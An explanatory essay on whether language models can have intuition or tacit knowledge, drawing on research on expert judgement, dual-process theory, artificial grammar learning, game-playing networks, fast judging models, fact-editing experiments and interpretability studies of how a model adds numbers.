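# Whether language models can have intuition, and what this means for definitions of AGI

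## What is meant by intuition, tacit knowledge and a statistical language model

Psychologists who study expertise use "intuition" to mean a judgement that comes quickly and without steps that the judge can report. Doctors, chess players, cooks and firefighters all depend on it. In one incident, a fire captain led his crew into a house and found flames in a room towards the rear. The crew sprayed them, but the water did not have the expected effect. The captain noticed that the house was unusually hot and quiet. He did not know why, or that the main fire was in the basement, but he ordered everyone out shortly before the floor collapsed.

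The story comes from *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), a study of American fire commanders led by the psychologist Gary Klein. The captain put his order down to a "sixth sense", but Klein and his colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together in a house fire. The story has two weaknesses as evidence. The captain described the fire ten years after it happened, and the study contains two versions of the ending. In one he seems to be out of the building when the floor collapses. In the other he is still inside, worried about a man he believes to be missing, and has to jump from a window.

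The evidence goes beyond his case. The team interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience and identified 156 points at which a commander could have chosen differently. In over 80 per cent of them, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and did what that type calls for, without considering anything else. Commanders showed any sign of comparing options side by side in under 12 per cent. These accounts are also recollections, but the officers had picked hard cases, which should, if anything, have involved more comparison of options.

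A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Its training data may include thousands of accounts of house fires, but it has never been in one. The question is whether it can have anything comparable to what the captain had. The answer also matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across the range of mental tasks, though definitions differ. If skilled human work depends on judgements that nobody can put into words, a system that matches people must make such judgements too. The people who decide whether a system has reached AGI will also rely on their own judgement.

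### Three senses of one word

The captain recognised that the scene fitted no kind of house fire he knew. He also knew more than he could say, since he gave the order before he could have explained it. And he felt a hunch, which he described by saying, "The quietness got me." Pattern recognition, knowledge that can't be put into words and the feeling of a hunch usually occur together in people, so ordinary speech calls all three "intuition".

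A hunch can occur without recognition, though. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes some of the clearest cases. Klein wrote it with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how well they would do. The training school's statistics later showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of knowing stayed as strong as before.

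Good judgement is also possible without hunches or tacit knowledge. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements, with one weight for each of the test's eleven scales, and tested both clinicians and equations on new cases. The equations almost always beat the clinicians they imitated, apparently because an equation applies its weights the same way every time and a person does not. An equation has no hunches, and its method can be written down in full. A small child who can tell dogs from cats has tacit knowledge, since the child cannot state the cues, but does not experience the judgement as a hunch.

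Much of the dispute about machines comes from switching between these senses of intuition. One person may point out that a program spots tumours as reliably as a radiologist, which shows that it recognises patterns. Another may reply that the program feels nothing when it does so, which is a point about hunches. Both may well be right, since they mean different things by intuition.

### Recognition, and the two systems

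In the 1992 article *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, writes that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." He imagines a gifted cook whose friend asks how long a dish should stay in the oven. She answers at once, and adds that she has no systematic rules, only intuition and experience. Simon thinks she has just stated the psychological theory of expertise. The situation provides a cue, and the cue gives her access to the answer in her memory. Recognising a friend works the same way. You know at a glance who it is, but you could not list her features well enough for a stranger to pick her out, because you are aware of the result of recognition and not of the process.

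The best support for this account comes from chess. A master who plays many weaker opponents at once hardly looks ahead, and Simon reports that such play is only a little weaker than the master's tournament play. Simon and William Chase had earlier estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns on the board at sight.

Simon's definition deliberately removes the mystery from intuition by keeping pattern recognition, treating the inability to explain a judgment as a side effect, and leaving out the feeling of having a hunch. Kahneman and Klein both endorse it. A critic who thinks this feeling helps produce the judgment will say that Simon has defined something other than intuition. Others think the definition could include machines, since it doesn't mention a brain, and Simon himself held that programs built from if-then rules could do the same thing.

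Kahneman calls fast, automatic and almost effortless thinking System 1, and slow, deliberate and tiring thinking System 2. Working out 17 × 24 or filling in a tax form uses System 2, while the captain's alarm came from System 1. System 1 also produces most people's first answer to a well-known puzzle, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is the price of the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 by itself, and the right answer is five cents. About half the students at places like Harvard and MIT got it wrong, as did around 90 per cent at some less selective universities. The speed and ease of an answer therefore don't show whether it comes from skill.

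Many psychologists doubt that thinking divides neatly into two systems. In *Intuitive and Reflective Inferences*, a 2009 chapter, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber complained that theorists offer "a bundle of contrasting features", such as fast against slow, automatic against controlled, and association against rules, instead of a principled distinction. These features need not occur together. Adding two and two follows a rule, yet the answer comes immediately and without effort. In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, published the same year, Keren and Schul questioned both the evidence for two separate systems and the coherence of the idea.

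Evans and Stanovich (2013) still defend dual-process theory but no longer speak of two systems. They distinguish two types of process. Type 1 runs by itself, and Type 2 draws on working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about. Joshua Mugg's *The dual-process turn* (2016) argues that this revision fails too. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe such theories as popular in behavioural economics and the study of moral reasoning but "in retreat within the psychology of reasoning itself". That judgment needs a little discounting, because they promote a rival theory on which deliberate reasoning is itself intuition, applied to reasons. Still, "System 1" is safest used as shorthand. The claim that a language model has only System 1 is ambiguous, because being fast, being unable to explain and being prone to error are separate features. A commentary on the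 subject, *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, similarly recommends testing case by case how far a given process in people has the features of either system.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about when an intuition deserves trust, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, and a person who has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Burning buildings and sick infants give warning signs, but share prices give hardly any, since they already reflect whatever the public knows. Long-range political forecasting has the same problem. In Philip Tetlock's study of it, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

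Feedback can also mislead. The article retells the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions were very often right.

The conditions apply to tasks more than to people. An auditor may be excellent at judging accounts receivable and poor at detecting fraud. Confidence does not show whether an intuition is sound, because sound and unsound intuitions feel the same. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning it, rather than by how sure the person feels. That advice applies fairly well to machines, since we can examine a program's training history without first deciding whether it feels anything.

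### Tacit knowledge

The literature on intuition as knowing more than one can say begins with Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. He used the term tacit knowledge for knowledge that guides what people do but that they cannot fully put into words, and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) retell his opening example in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*. (Their larger purpose is to argue for a kind of computer memory, and two of them work for the firm that sells it.) We can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually cannot say how. The police used to help witnesses build a likeness with an Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines. The kit only works because witnesses can already match each drawing against the face they remember, though they cannot describe how they do it.

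Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. A pianist relies on an awareness of their fingers while attending to the music, and falters when they attend to their fingers instead. Polanyi also held that explicit knowledge, which people can write down as statements or procedures, always depends on tacit knowledge in whoever uses it. A manual is no use to someone who cannot tell when its instructions apply. Klein and colleagues found the same problem when they studied firefighters. The rule "if the roof is about to collapse, get out" is obviously correct but not very helpful, because the expertise lies in knowing that the roof is about to collapse. One commander could tell by how spongy the roof felt underfoot. To a beginner every roof can feel spongy, and the researchers concluded that there is no way to describe the difference.

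Later writers disagree about how much tacit knowledge people can put into words. The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi described a cycle in which people turn tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, through metaphors and models for instance, and back again. Haridimos Tsoukas objected that this ignores the part of tacit knowledge that Polanyi thought could not be put into words. A study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit gives some support to both sides. The nurses could spot infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Interviewers asked them about particular incidents in detail and compiled a list of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. One of the study's two researchers and another colleague then confirmed the findings with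 nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme for new nurses. With help, then, the nurses could describe much of what they had been unable to explain, though having a list of cues is not the same as being able to see them in a particular child.

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 2010 that "tacit" covers three kinds of knowledge, which differ in whether anyone could ever make them explicit. One kind, relational tacit knowledge, is what people could tell each other but don't, because it is secret or tedious to write down, or because the expert does not realise that others lack it. Collins had found an example in the 1970s, when he studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None managed it from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working one.

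Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. The usual example is riding a bicycle. Physicists can write down the mechanics of balance, but no rider could apply the formula fast enough to stay up. A machine might, so Collins sees no barrier in principle to building the skill into one. The commander's feel for a spongy roof is probably also somatic, and a sensor could replace the boot.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by taking part. Riding a bicycle through city traffic requires it. The rider has to know what a driver's glance means and when it is acceptable or rude to push in, and these conventions vary between cities and change over time. According to Chuma and colleagues, Collins holds that relational knowledge can be made explicit, that machines can reproduce somatic knowledge, and that there is no prospect of making collective knowledge explicit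 in the foreseeable future. His case against language models rests on the last claim.

### How a language model learns and answers

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights, many billions of them in the larger models, which start out random. Software cuts the training text into pieces, each a word or part of a word. The network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece that could come next. The training program then checks which piece did come next and works out a penalty, the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network had given to it:

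loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next piece)

Suppose the text runs "the crew got out, and a minute later the floor" and the next word is "collapsed". If the network gave "collapsed" a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. If it gave 0.05, the loss is 3.0, and if it gave 1, the loss is zero. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The push on the score for the correct word is proportional to one minus its probability, which is 0.4 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, so the network changes more when it gave the correct word a low probability. The program repeats this over trillions of pieces of text.

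Nobody writes the model a rule about floors. It is "statistical" in the sense that whatever regularities in the text help with prediction tend to end up in its weights, whether they concern grammar, chemistry or the way fire captains talk. Programmers could read the if-then rules in the programs Simon had in mind, but researchers can print out every weight in a language model and still struggle to say what rule, if any, a group of them carries out.

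By Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, a language model's training looks good in that the feedback is instant and unambiguous, and there is far more of it than any person gets in a lifetime. But the feedback is oddly limited to what comes next in a text, and a sentence can be a good prediction without being true.

Developers usually train the model further. In one method, people compare two answers to the same request and say which they prefer, and a separate network learns to score answers in a way that predicts those choices. In the common version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(B − A)), where A and B are the answers' scores. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73 per cent. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Another method uses outcomes that a computer can check, such as whether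 a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests, and strengthens whatever led to success. For these tasks, the feedback does concern something beyond the text.

The trained model produces text in a loop. Each run of the input through the network, called a forward pass, gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the result. For an input of a given length, every pass takes roughly the same amount of computation, however hard the question is.

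This gives a model two ways to answer. If "408" counts as a single piece of text, a model that answers 17 × 24 straight away must get from the question to 408 in one forward pass. A model that writes out steps first can write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the two add up to 408. Each line becomes part of the input for later passes, so the model can use its earlier results. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out steps like these, sometimes at great length, before it answers.

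The single pass and the written steps correspond only loosely to System 1 and System 2. The single pass is quick and shows no steps, but the written steps also come from a series of forward passes, and they may not accurately record the computation that led to the answer. People's explanations of their own thinking can also be inaccurate, which is why the researchers who interviewed the nurses took them back through particular cases instead of simply asking them to explain themselves.

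## The view that intuition is learned pattern recognition and models can have it

If Simon was right that intuition is nothing more than recognition, a network that has learned from enough cases should be able to have it. Few people who believe this set out the argument step by step, but it goes roughly as follows.

1. Human intuition is recognition, and people build it up from experience of many cases.
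2. Along the way they pick up regularities that they can use but cannot state.
3. Training a network to predict also builds regularities into it, and nobody states those either.
4. What makes a judgement intuitive is how the judge acquired it and how it works, not what the judge is made of.
5. So the quick judgement of a trained network is the same kind of thing as human intuition.

The claim that the material doesn't matter is a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, in a brain or in anything else. Someone who thinks a hunch has to be felt will reject it. On this view, Goldberg's equations, fitted to clinicians' judgements, would also have intuition, though few people would say that of an equation with eleven weights. A defender can answer that Goldberg's equation is a short, explicit rule, while nobody can turn the billions of weights in a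 language model into a rule. But then whether a network has intuition depends partly on how well we understand it, and it would lose its intuition if researchers learned to interpret its weights.

### Who holds it

In his Nobel *Banquet speech*, Geoffrey Hinton (2024) said that the new AI built from neural networks "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning". People often quote the line because Hinton shared that year's physics prize for work on such networks. Modeling intuition could mean having it or only reproducing its results, and Hinton did not say which he meant.

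Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Hallucinations"*, quote the same line as a warning. They compare language models to System 1, describing them as fast and fluent but unable to correct themselves, and conclude that human reason has to govern them. They stress that the comparison is a metaphor and does not imply that models have a psychology.

In *The Bitter AGI Lesson*, the machine learning engineer Iman Mirzadeh goes much further than Hinton. Mirzadeh divides intelligence into search, which finds candidate answers, and reasoning, which checks them. With unlimited time, a program could generate every possible sequence of words and check each one. People can't do that, so they start with whatever comes to mind. Mirzadeh writes that "intuition is the heuristic of our search algorithm", meaning a rough guide to where to look. This guide comes from experience, and experience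 is data, so fitting a network to data should produce intuition. Mirzadeh thinks today's models already have "much better intuition than you and I will ever have", and that planning and formal reasoning remain unsolved.

This view is useful because it lets us measure intuition by how few tries a person or model needs to reach a good answer. But Mirzadeh's evidence is that models make beautiful paintings and moving music, which shows that people like what models produce, not that models' first guesses beat an expert's. Mirzadeh also grants that people learn from far fewer examples than models do. Mirzadeh's remark about reasoning is out of date, since reasoning models now write long proofs and working programs.

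### Learning a grammar without knowing it

The main evidence that people absorb rules they cannot state began with the psychologist Arthur Reber, who wanted a laboratory version of how people learn a language. For a 1967 paper, he invented a small grammar. *Implicit and Explicit Learning in Psychology and SLA* (Sawyer, 1996) describes it as a map of six points joined by arrows, each carrying one of the letters T, P, V, X and S. To make a string, you start at the first point, follow arrows to the last, and write down the letters you pass. TXS, PVV and PTTVPS are valid. SXS is invalid because no arrow leaving the first point carries an S, and PV is invalid because it stops before the last point. Some arrows loop back, so the grammar can produce infinitely many strings.

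Participants memorised a set of valid strings. Reber told them only afterwards that the strings followed rules, then asked them to sort new strings by whether they fitted the rules. They sorted about 79 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but could not say what the rules were.

Psychologists spent the next few decades arguing over what these people had learned. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, gave one group whole strings to study and another group only a list of the letter pairs that occurred in them. The two groups judged new strings equally well. Knowing the pairs is enough to judge many strings in this grammar. PVVS contains the pair VS, which no valid string contains, so someone who knows the pairs will reject it without knowing the map. The same person would wrongly accept TVV, because TV occurs in PTTVPS and VV in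 PVV. The grammar doesn't allow a V straight after an opening T.

So perhaps people learn fragments of the grammar and know that they know them, but the evidence on awareness is mixed. *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning* (Dienes, Broadbent and Berry, 1991) found that the rules people volunteered were not enough to explain how well they sorted the strings, but that their judgments of isolated parts of strings were. People apparently had the knowledge in pieces and could show it when asked about the right piece, as the neonatal nurses could. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* describes an experiment in which participants were right 65 per cent of the time even when they said they were literally guessing, but there were only ten participants and their scores varied widely.

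Better evidence comes from people with amnesia. *Implicit Learning*, a chapter by Paul Reber (not Arthur Reber), Batterink and colleagues, points out that researchers cannot easily prove that healthy people learned without any awareness, because healthy people always remember something of what they studied. Damage to the medial temporal lobe, which the brain needs to store new facts and events, severely impairs this kind of memory. In experiments published in 1992, Knowlton, Ramus and Squire found that patients with this damage learned artificial grammars normally. It is hard to see how they could have done so by recalling the strings.

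Arthur Reber also claimed that unconscious learning is better than deliberate effort. In his experiments, people who tried to work out the rules did worse than people who memorised. Sawyer shows that this result has held up badly. Two other teams, one of them Dienes and colleagues, repeated the comparison and found no difference. But Reber found in 1969 that people kept nearly all their accuracy when he swapped the letters for a new set. A list of familiar pairs should be useless with unfamiliar letters, so people probably learn something more general than pairs, though less than the whole map.

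None of this weakens the comparison with machines much, and some of it helps. A network also learns which letters tend to follow which when it learns to predict the next letter. But this makes the shared ability look rather shallow. Sceptics often say that language models have learned only surface regularities of wording like these, with no grasp of what produces them.

### Networks that play games

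Games are a good test because the rules are known and anyone can check whether a move is legal. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network of the kind used for language models to predict the next move in Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. They gave it only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error. It could hardly have done this just by learning which move tends to follow which, because whether a move is legal depends on how the discs are arranged on the board.

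Li and colleagues then trained small programs to read the position of the discs from the numbers inside the network, and these mostly succeeded. When they changed those numbers to match a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position. So at least in this simple setting, learning to predict moves produced something like an internal board, which the network used to make its predictions.

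The best-known network to acquire good judgement in a game was part of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Its developers first trained the network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games. It predicted the right move 57 per cent of the time. They then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. After that, it could beat a good conventional Go program in most games without looking ahead.

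AlphaGo did look ahead, however, and its network suggested which moves to explore. A typical position in Go has about 250 legal moves, so there are nearly four billion possible sequences of four moves. If the network suggests ten plausible moves at each step, there are only ten thousand. Mirzadeh gives intuition this same role. Rosenbacke and colleagues quote the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who describes his own play in roughly the same way. He says he usually feels at once what to do and spends the rest of his time checking it.

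In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues removed the checking altogether by training a network to judge chess moves in a single forward pass. It played at grandmaster level without search. But the network learned its judgements from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that had searched through each position and rated the possible moves. Someone could object that the network only stores the results of another program's calculation, but a master also relies on stored calculation, up to a point, since much of what a master now sees at a glance took analysis the first time. The result shows that a network can turn slow calculation into quick recognition, but not that the recognition could have arisen without the calculation.

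### Models built to judge and write nothing

By 2026 companies were selling this kind of quick judgement as a product. Software has to make many small decisions, such as whether an email is spam or which department should handle a complaint. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, estimates that a language model typically takes 0.5 to 5 seconds to make one of these decisions, while a specialised model takes 10 to 70 milliseconds. TypeSafe AI released the first of these specialised models, Jev, and named the category "System One models" after Kahneman's System 1.

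The name has not made the terminology any clearer. Roitman calls ordinary language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce text one piece at a time, while Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the same models to System 1. Roitman is describing the slow loop that produces a whole answer, and Rosenbacke and colleagues are describing the prediction of each piece within that loop.

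Jev's makers have not published its design, but Ding, Jin and Ji (2026) describe an open model of the same type in *Bongard*. They released the model in September 2026 through their company, AgentBull. The name comes from Bongard problems, visual puzzles in which the solver must find the hidden rule that separates two sets of figures. They define machine intuition as an ability to learn relationships within situations and to judge directly from them. The term describes a trained skill, and they do not claim that the model has hunches or experiences anything.

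A request to Bongard consists of a situation, such as a contract or a web page, and some questions, each with a fixed list of possible answers. One half of the network, the encoder, reads the situation once. The other half, the decoder, takes each question separately and refers back to that single reading, so that 32 questions about one page take 221 milliseconds instead of more than a second. A small component at the end gives each possible answer a score, and converts the scores into probabilities:

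probability of answer *i* = e^(score of *i*) / (sum of e^(score) over all the answers)

When the scores of two answers differ by 2, the higher-scoring answer gets a probability of 88 per cent. In an example from Ding and colleagues, the model is given a situation with seven items in stock and asked whether at least eight are available. It returns a probability of 3 per cent.

Bongard therefore meets the definition of intuition as quick judgement without reportable steps, but in a rather trivial way. Reber's participants could not state the rules even though they could talk. Bongard produces no text, so its failure to give reasons is not evidence about what kind of knowledge it has.

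Ding and colleagues trained the model in three stages, starting from an existing Google model that had already learned from large amounts of text. In the first stage they gave it 27 million judgements with known or estimated answers, drawn from documents, tables, code and images. It learned to answer well, but some of its skill depended on how they phrased the question. When they reversed true-or-false questions so that the right answer flipped, it was right only 44.8 per cent of the time.

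The second stage was meant to fix this. The network received the same content in two forms, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and training made its internal summaries of the two more like each other and less like those of unrelated material. On 14,606 rephrasings of 4,096 questions that Ding and colleagues had held back, accuracy rose from 75.7 to 85.9 per cent, and on reversed questions it rose to 71.1 per cent. They can't attribute the whole gain to matching the summaries, because the stage also included additional ordinary training on reworded questions. A short comparison run without the matching showed that matching changed the summaries a great deal, but Ding and colleagues say they have not yet shown that it improves decisions.

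After all three stages, Bongard got 78.05 per cent of the 23,900 decisions in a public test called DecisionBench right, placing fourth of 61 systems. Jev got 72.0 per cent and the general-purpose language model GPT-5.6 Luna got 69.9. Bongard is much weaker at games that reward looking ahead. In Othello, with another program listing the legal moves and some facts about each, it won 24 of 32 games against an opponent that took whatever it could, but only 4 of 32 against one that looked two moves ahead. It also tends to accept wrong worked solutions as correct, which is a serious weakness in a model meant for judging.

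### Feedback on words and feedback on results

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition include good feedback, but a model that learns by predicting text gets feedback only on wording. If its training text includes hospital notes, it does well by predicting the diagnosis in the notes, even when that diagnosis is wrong. For example, a model trained on notes from the physician who spread typhoid with his hands would have learned that he was good at diagnosing the disease.

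This is a real weakness, but it can be overstated. Hospital notes often record what happened next, such as a positive blood test or the patient going home. To predict those sentences well, a network has to learn something about infections as well as about how doctors write. How much it can learn this way depends on what people wrote down. For example, the spongy roof that alerted one fire commander to danger is in print only because researchers asked him about it.

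A more direct reply is to train models on results. Developers already do this for mathematics and programming, and Bongard's third stage extends it to judging what an action will lead to. Ding and colleagues built 29 simulated environments, including games, grid worlds and business simulators. From a given position, the software tries every legal action and records what follows, either by continuing play many times or by calculating the result exactly. The model then learns to match the recorded frequencies.

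Suppose an action succeeds in 70 per cent of the trials and the model gives it a probability *q* of success. The average loss is

−[0.7 × ln(*q*) + 0.3 × ln(1 − *q*)]

This comes to 0.61 if *q* is 0.7, 0.69 if *q* is 0.5, and 1.39 if *q* is 0.99. The model does best by giving the true frequency, and its loss is much higher if it is too sure. After this stage Bongard gave heads and tails a probability of 0.500 each. When Ding and colleagues asked eight chat models to pick heads or tails at random, forty times each, four chose heads every time.

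During the third stage, accuracy on a fixed set of 16,992 questions from the simulated environments rose from 50.6 to 64.8 per cent. This is good evidence that feedback on results can improve quick judgement of consequences, at least where the model has practised. Scores also rose on tests that Ding and colleagues had kept out of the training, in one case from 45.2 to 73.9 per cent, which looks like a more general improvement. But the stage began with eight and a half hours of further training on questions with supplied answers, followed by only two and a half hours in the simulated environments. The published before-and-after scores on the outside tests cover both periods, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from feedback on results.

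The environments are also programs that follow fixed rules and report the result every time, so they meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions almost by design, unlike fires and hospital wards. Skill at one task may not carry over to another, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet directly tested how well Bongard judges consequences in environments it was not trained in.

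## The view that models hold tacit knowledge in their internal structure

Test scores like Bongard's measure how well a network judges, but they don't reveal its method. A network that tells cats from dogs may go by the ears or by the pupils, and on most photographs both methods give the same answer. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, the philosopher Céline Budding (2025) looks at the inner workings and argues that language models can hold tacit knowledge in the structure that produces their answers. Her definition comes from Martin Davies, who set out in 1990 what a neural network would need to know a rule. Davies concluded that the usual kind of network does not meet these requirements, but Budding thinks language models do.

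### Between following a rule and containing it

Davies holds that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if some part of its machinery implements the rule, though nobody wrote the rule into it. This lies between merely conforming to the rule, where the system's answers match those the rule would give, and having the rule written in by programmers, as with Cyc, a program that looks things up in a hand-built store of statements. Davies's idea is narrower than Polanyi's because it concerns how a system produces its answers, not whether it can explain them.

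Davies's account also answers an old objection. When Noam Chomsky proposed that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar, W. V. Quine replied that many different sets of rules fit the same sentences, and asked what could make one of them the set a speaker really uses. Davies's answer is that this depends on what causes the speaker's sentences.

Budding explains his conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist sights with either "Paris" or "Berlin". Semantic description requires the inputs and outputs to stand for something, which words do. Causal systematicity, the main condition, requires a single mechanism to handle all inputs that share a pattern of meaning. Every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, however worded, should reach "Paris" through the same part of the network, and every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate should reach "Berlin" through another. A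 network that had memorised each sentence separately could give identical answers and still fail this condition. A researcher can tell the two networks apart by changing the part that produces one answer about the tower, which will change all the other answers about it only if they share a mechanism.

Syntactic structure requires the inputs about the tower to share a physical property that sends them to the same mechanism, much as a postcode sends letters to the same van. The term does not refer to grammar here. Davies thought networks failed this condition. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with context, so "coffee" has a different pattern in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". Without a common property, nothing ensures that the same mechanism processes both.

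Budding replies by relaxing the condition. Language models first turn each word into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She thinks it is enough for similar inputs to have similar representations, since the network will then tend to process them alike. But similarity can't fully explain the network's answers. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both famous sights in European capitals, so their representations are probably similar too, yet the network has to give different answers for them. The case for Budding's view therefore depends mostly on experiments that alter a model.

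### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Her main example comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the numbers at every layer as it answered "Seattle". Next they added random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. Then they repeated the noisy run, but restored the recorded numbers at one place in the network at a time:

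effect of a place = P(Seattle, with noise and that place restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the model's original state at one place in the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of that recovery came from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each piece of text separately.

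Meng and colleagues suspected that these blocks work like a memory, in which a key (the subject) calls up a value (what the model has stored about it). If *W* is the table of weights that turns keys into values, they could write in a new fact with one small change:

new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ

Here *k* is the key for the Eiffel Tower and *v* is a value that makes the model answer "Rome". The edit uses a list of numbers *u* whose product with *k* is exactly 1 and whose product with other keys is as near to zero as possible. For the tower, the two *Wk* terms cancel and the block outputs *v*. For a key whose product with *u* is 0.02, the output moves by only a fiftieth of the change made for the tower.

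Meng and colleagues published an edit to a model called GPT-J that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The edited model treated the tower as being in Rome when prompted about travelling to it from Berlin, and it suggested Roman places when asked what was nearby, although nobody had trained it on those sentences. At one point Budding describes the tower's new location as Berlin instead, with the model mentioning the Brandenburg Gate on the walk there.

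They also tested the method on 2,000 other false facts. After an edit, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 99.1 per cent of rephrased prompts, compared with 18.6 per cent before. For similar subjects, whose facts should have stayed the same, the right answer had the higher probability 78.9 per cent of the time, down from 83.0. Ordinary further training on the new sentence carried over to rephrasings almost as well, but it cut the figure for similar subjects to 10.3 per cent.

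Budding argues that a network with a common mechanism for each fact should behave this way. The results are evidence against the idea that the model merely stores sentences one by one, but they leave many questions unanswered.

The edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, although a person who learns one has learned the other. The edit also depends on the subject's name. *But is it really in Rome*, a critique of the method, describes the new fact as appearing in prompts that contain the name, without changing everything the model associates with the building.

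A successful edit at one place also does not prove that the fact was stored there. When Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, edits in other places succeeded about as often as edits at the places the tracing had identified. A strong enough new entry may override a fact that the network had stored in several places. Budding accepts that the common mechanism may be spread over many layers and calls the evidence preliminary. One tower's location is hardly a rule in the sense that matters for expertise, because such a rule has to cover cases the expert has never met.

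### How a model adds 36 and 59

Addition is a better test because it follows a rule. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 in a single forward pass. They trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. Many of its 30 million units, called features, respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers worked out which features influenced which, and checked their findings by suppressing features in the original model.

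Two calculations run in parallel. One approximates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other adds only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is partly right, since the model does look up 6 + 9, but the rest describes the schoolbook method instead of the model's estimate. The researchers think this is because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations of the schoolbook method, but it learned its own method without anyone describing it.

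This looks like knowing more than one can tell, and it is also better evidence for causal systematicity than the tower that Meng and colleagues moved. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in astronomical tables and academic citations. To complete a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model in effect added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998. They found this shared mechanism already in the model, whereas Meng and colleagues had to insert theirs. However, the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases are successes.

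Later results from other models are partly consistent with this. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a general addition circuit in the open model Llama-3.1-8B that also splits into parallel calculations, each ambiguous by itself. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that a simple formula could read the rough size of a number from the internal state of another open model, Mistral-7B. The formula was almost perfect on artificial prompts but explained only about half the variation for numbers in scientific papers. The formula's success does not prove that the model uses this information.

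Other findings suggest a method closer to school arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports largely separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, with carrying apparently handled elsewhere. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on long sums, and all of them got worse as the numbers grew. Between 63 and 92 per cent of the errors, depending on the model, came from lining up the numbers wrongly or from slips in carrying when a column added up to 9 or 10. Children make the same mistakes in column addition, but a slightly wrong estimate would also cause errors when a column total is close to ten, so the errors do not show which method the models use.

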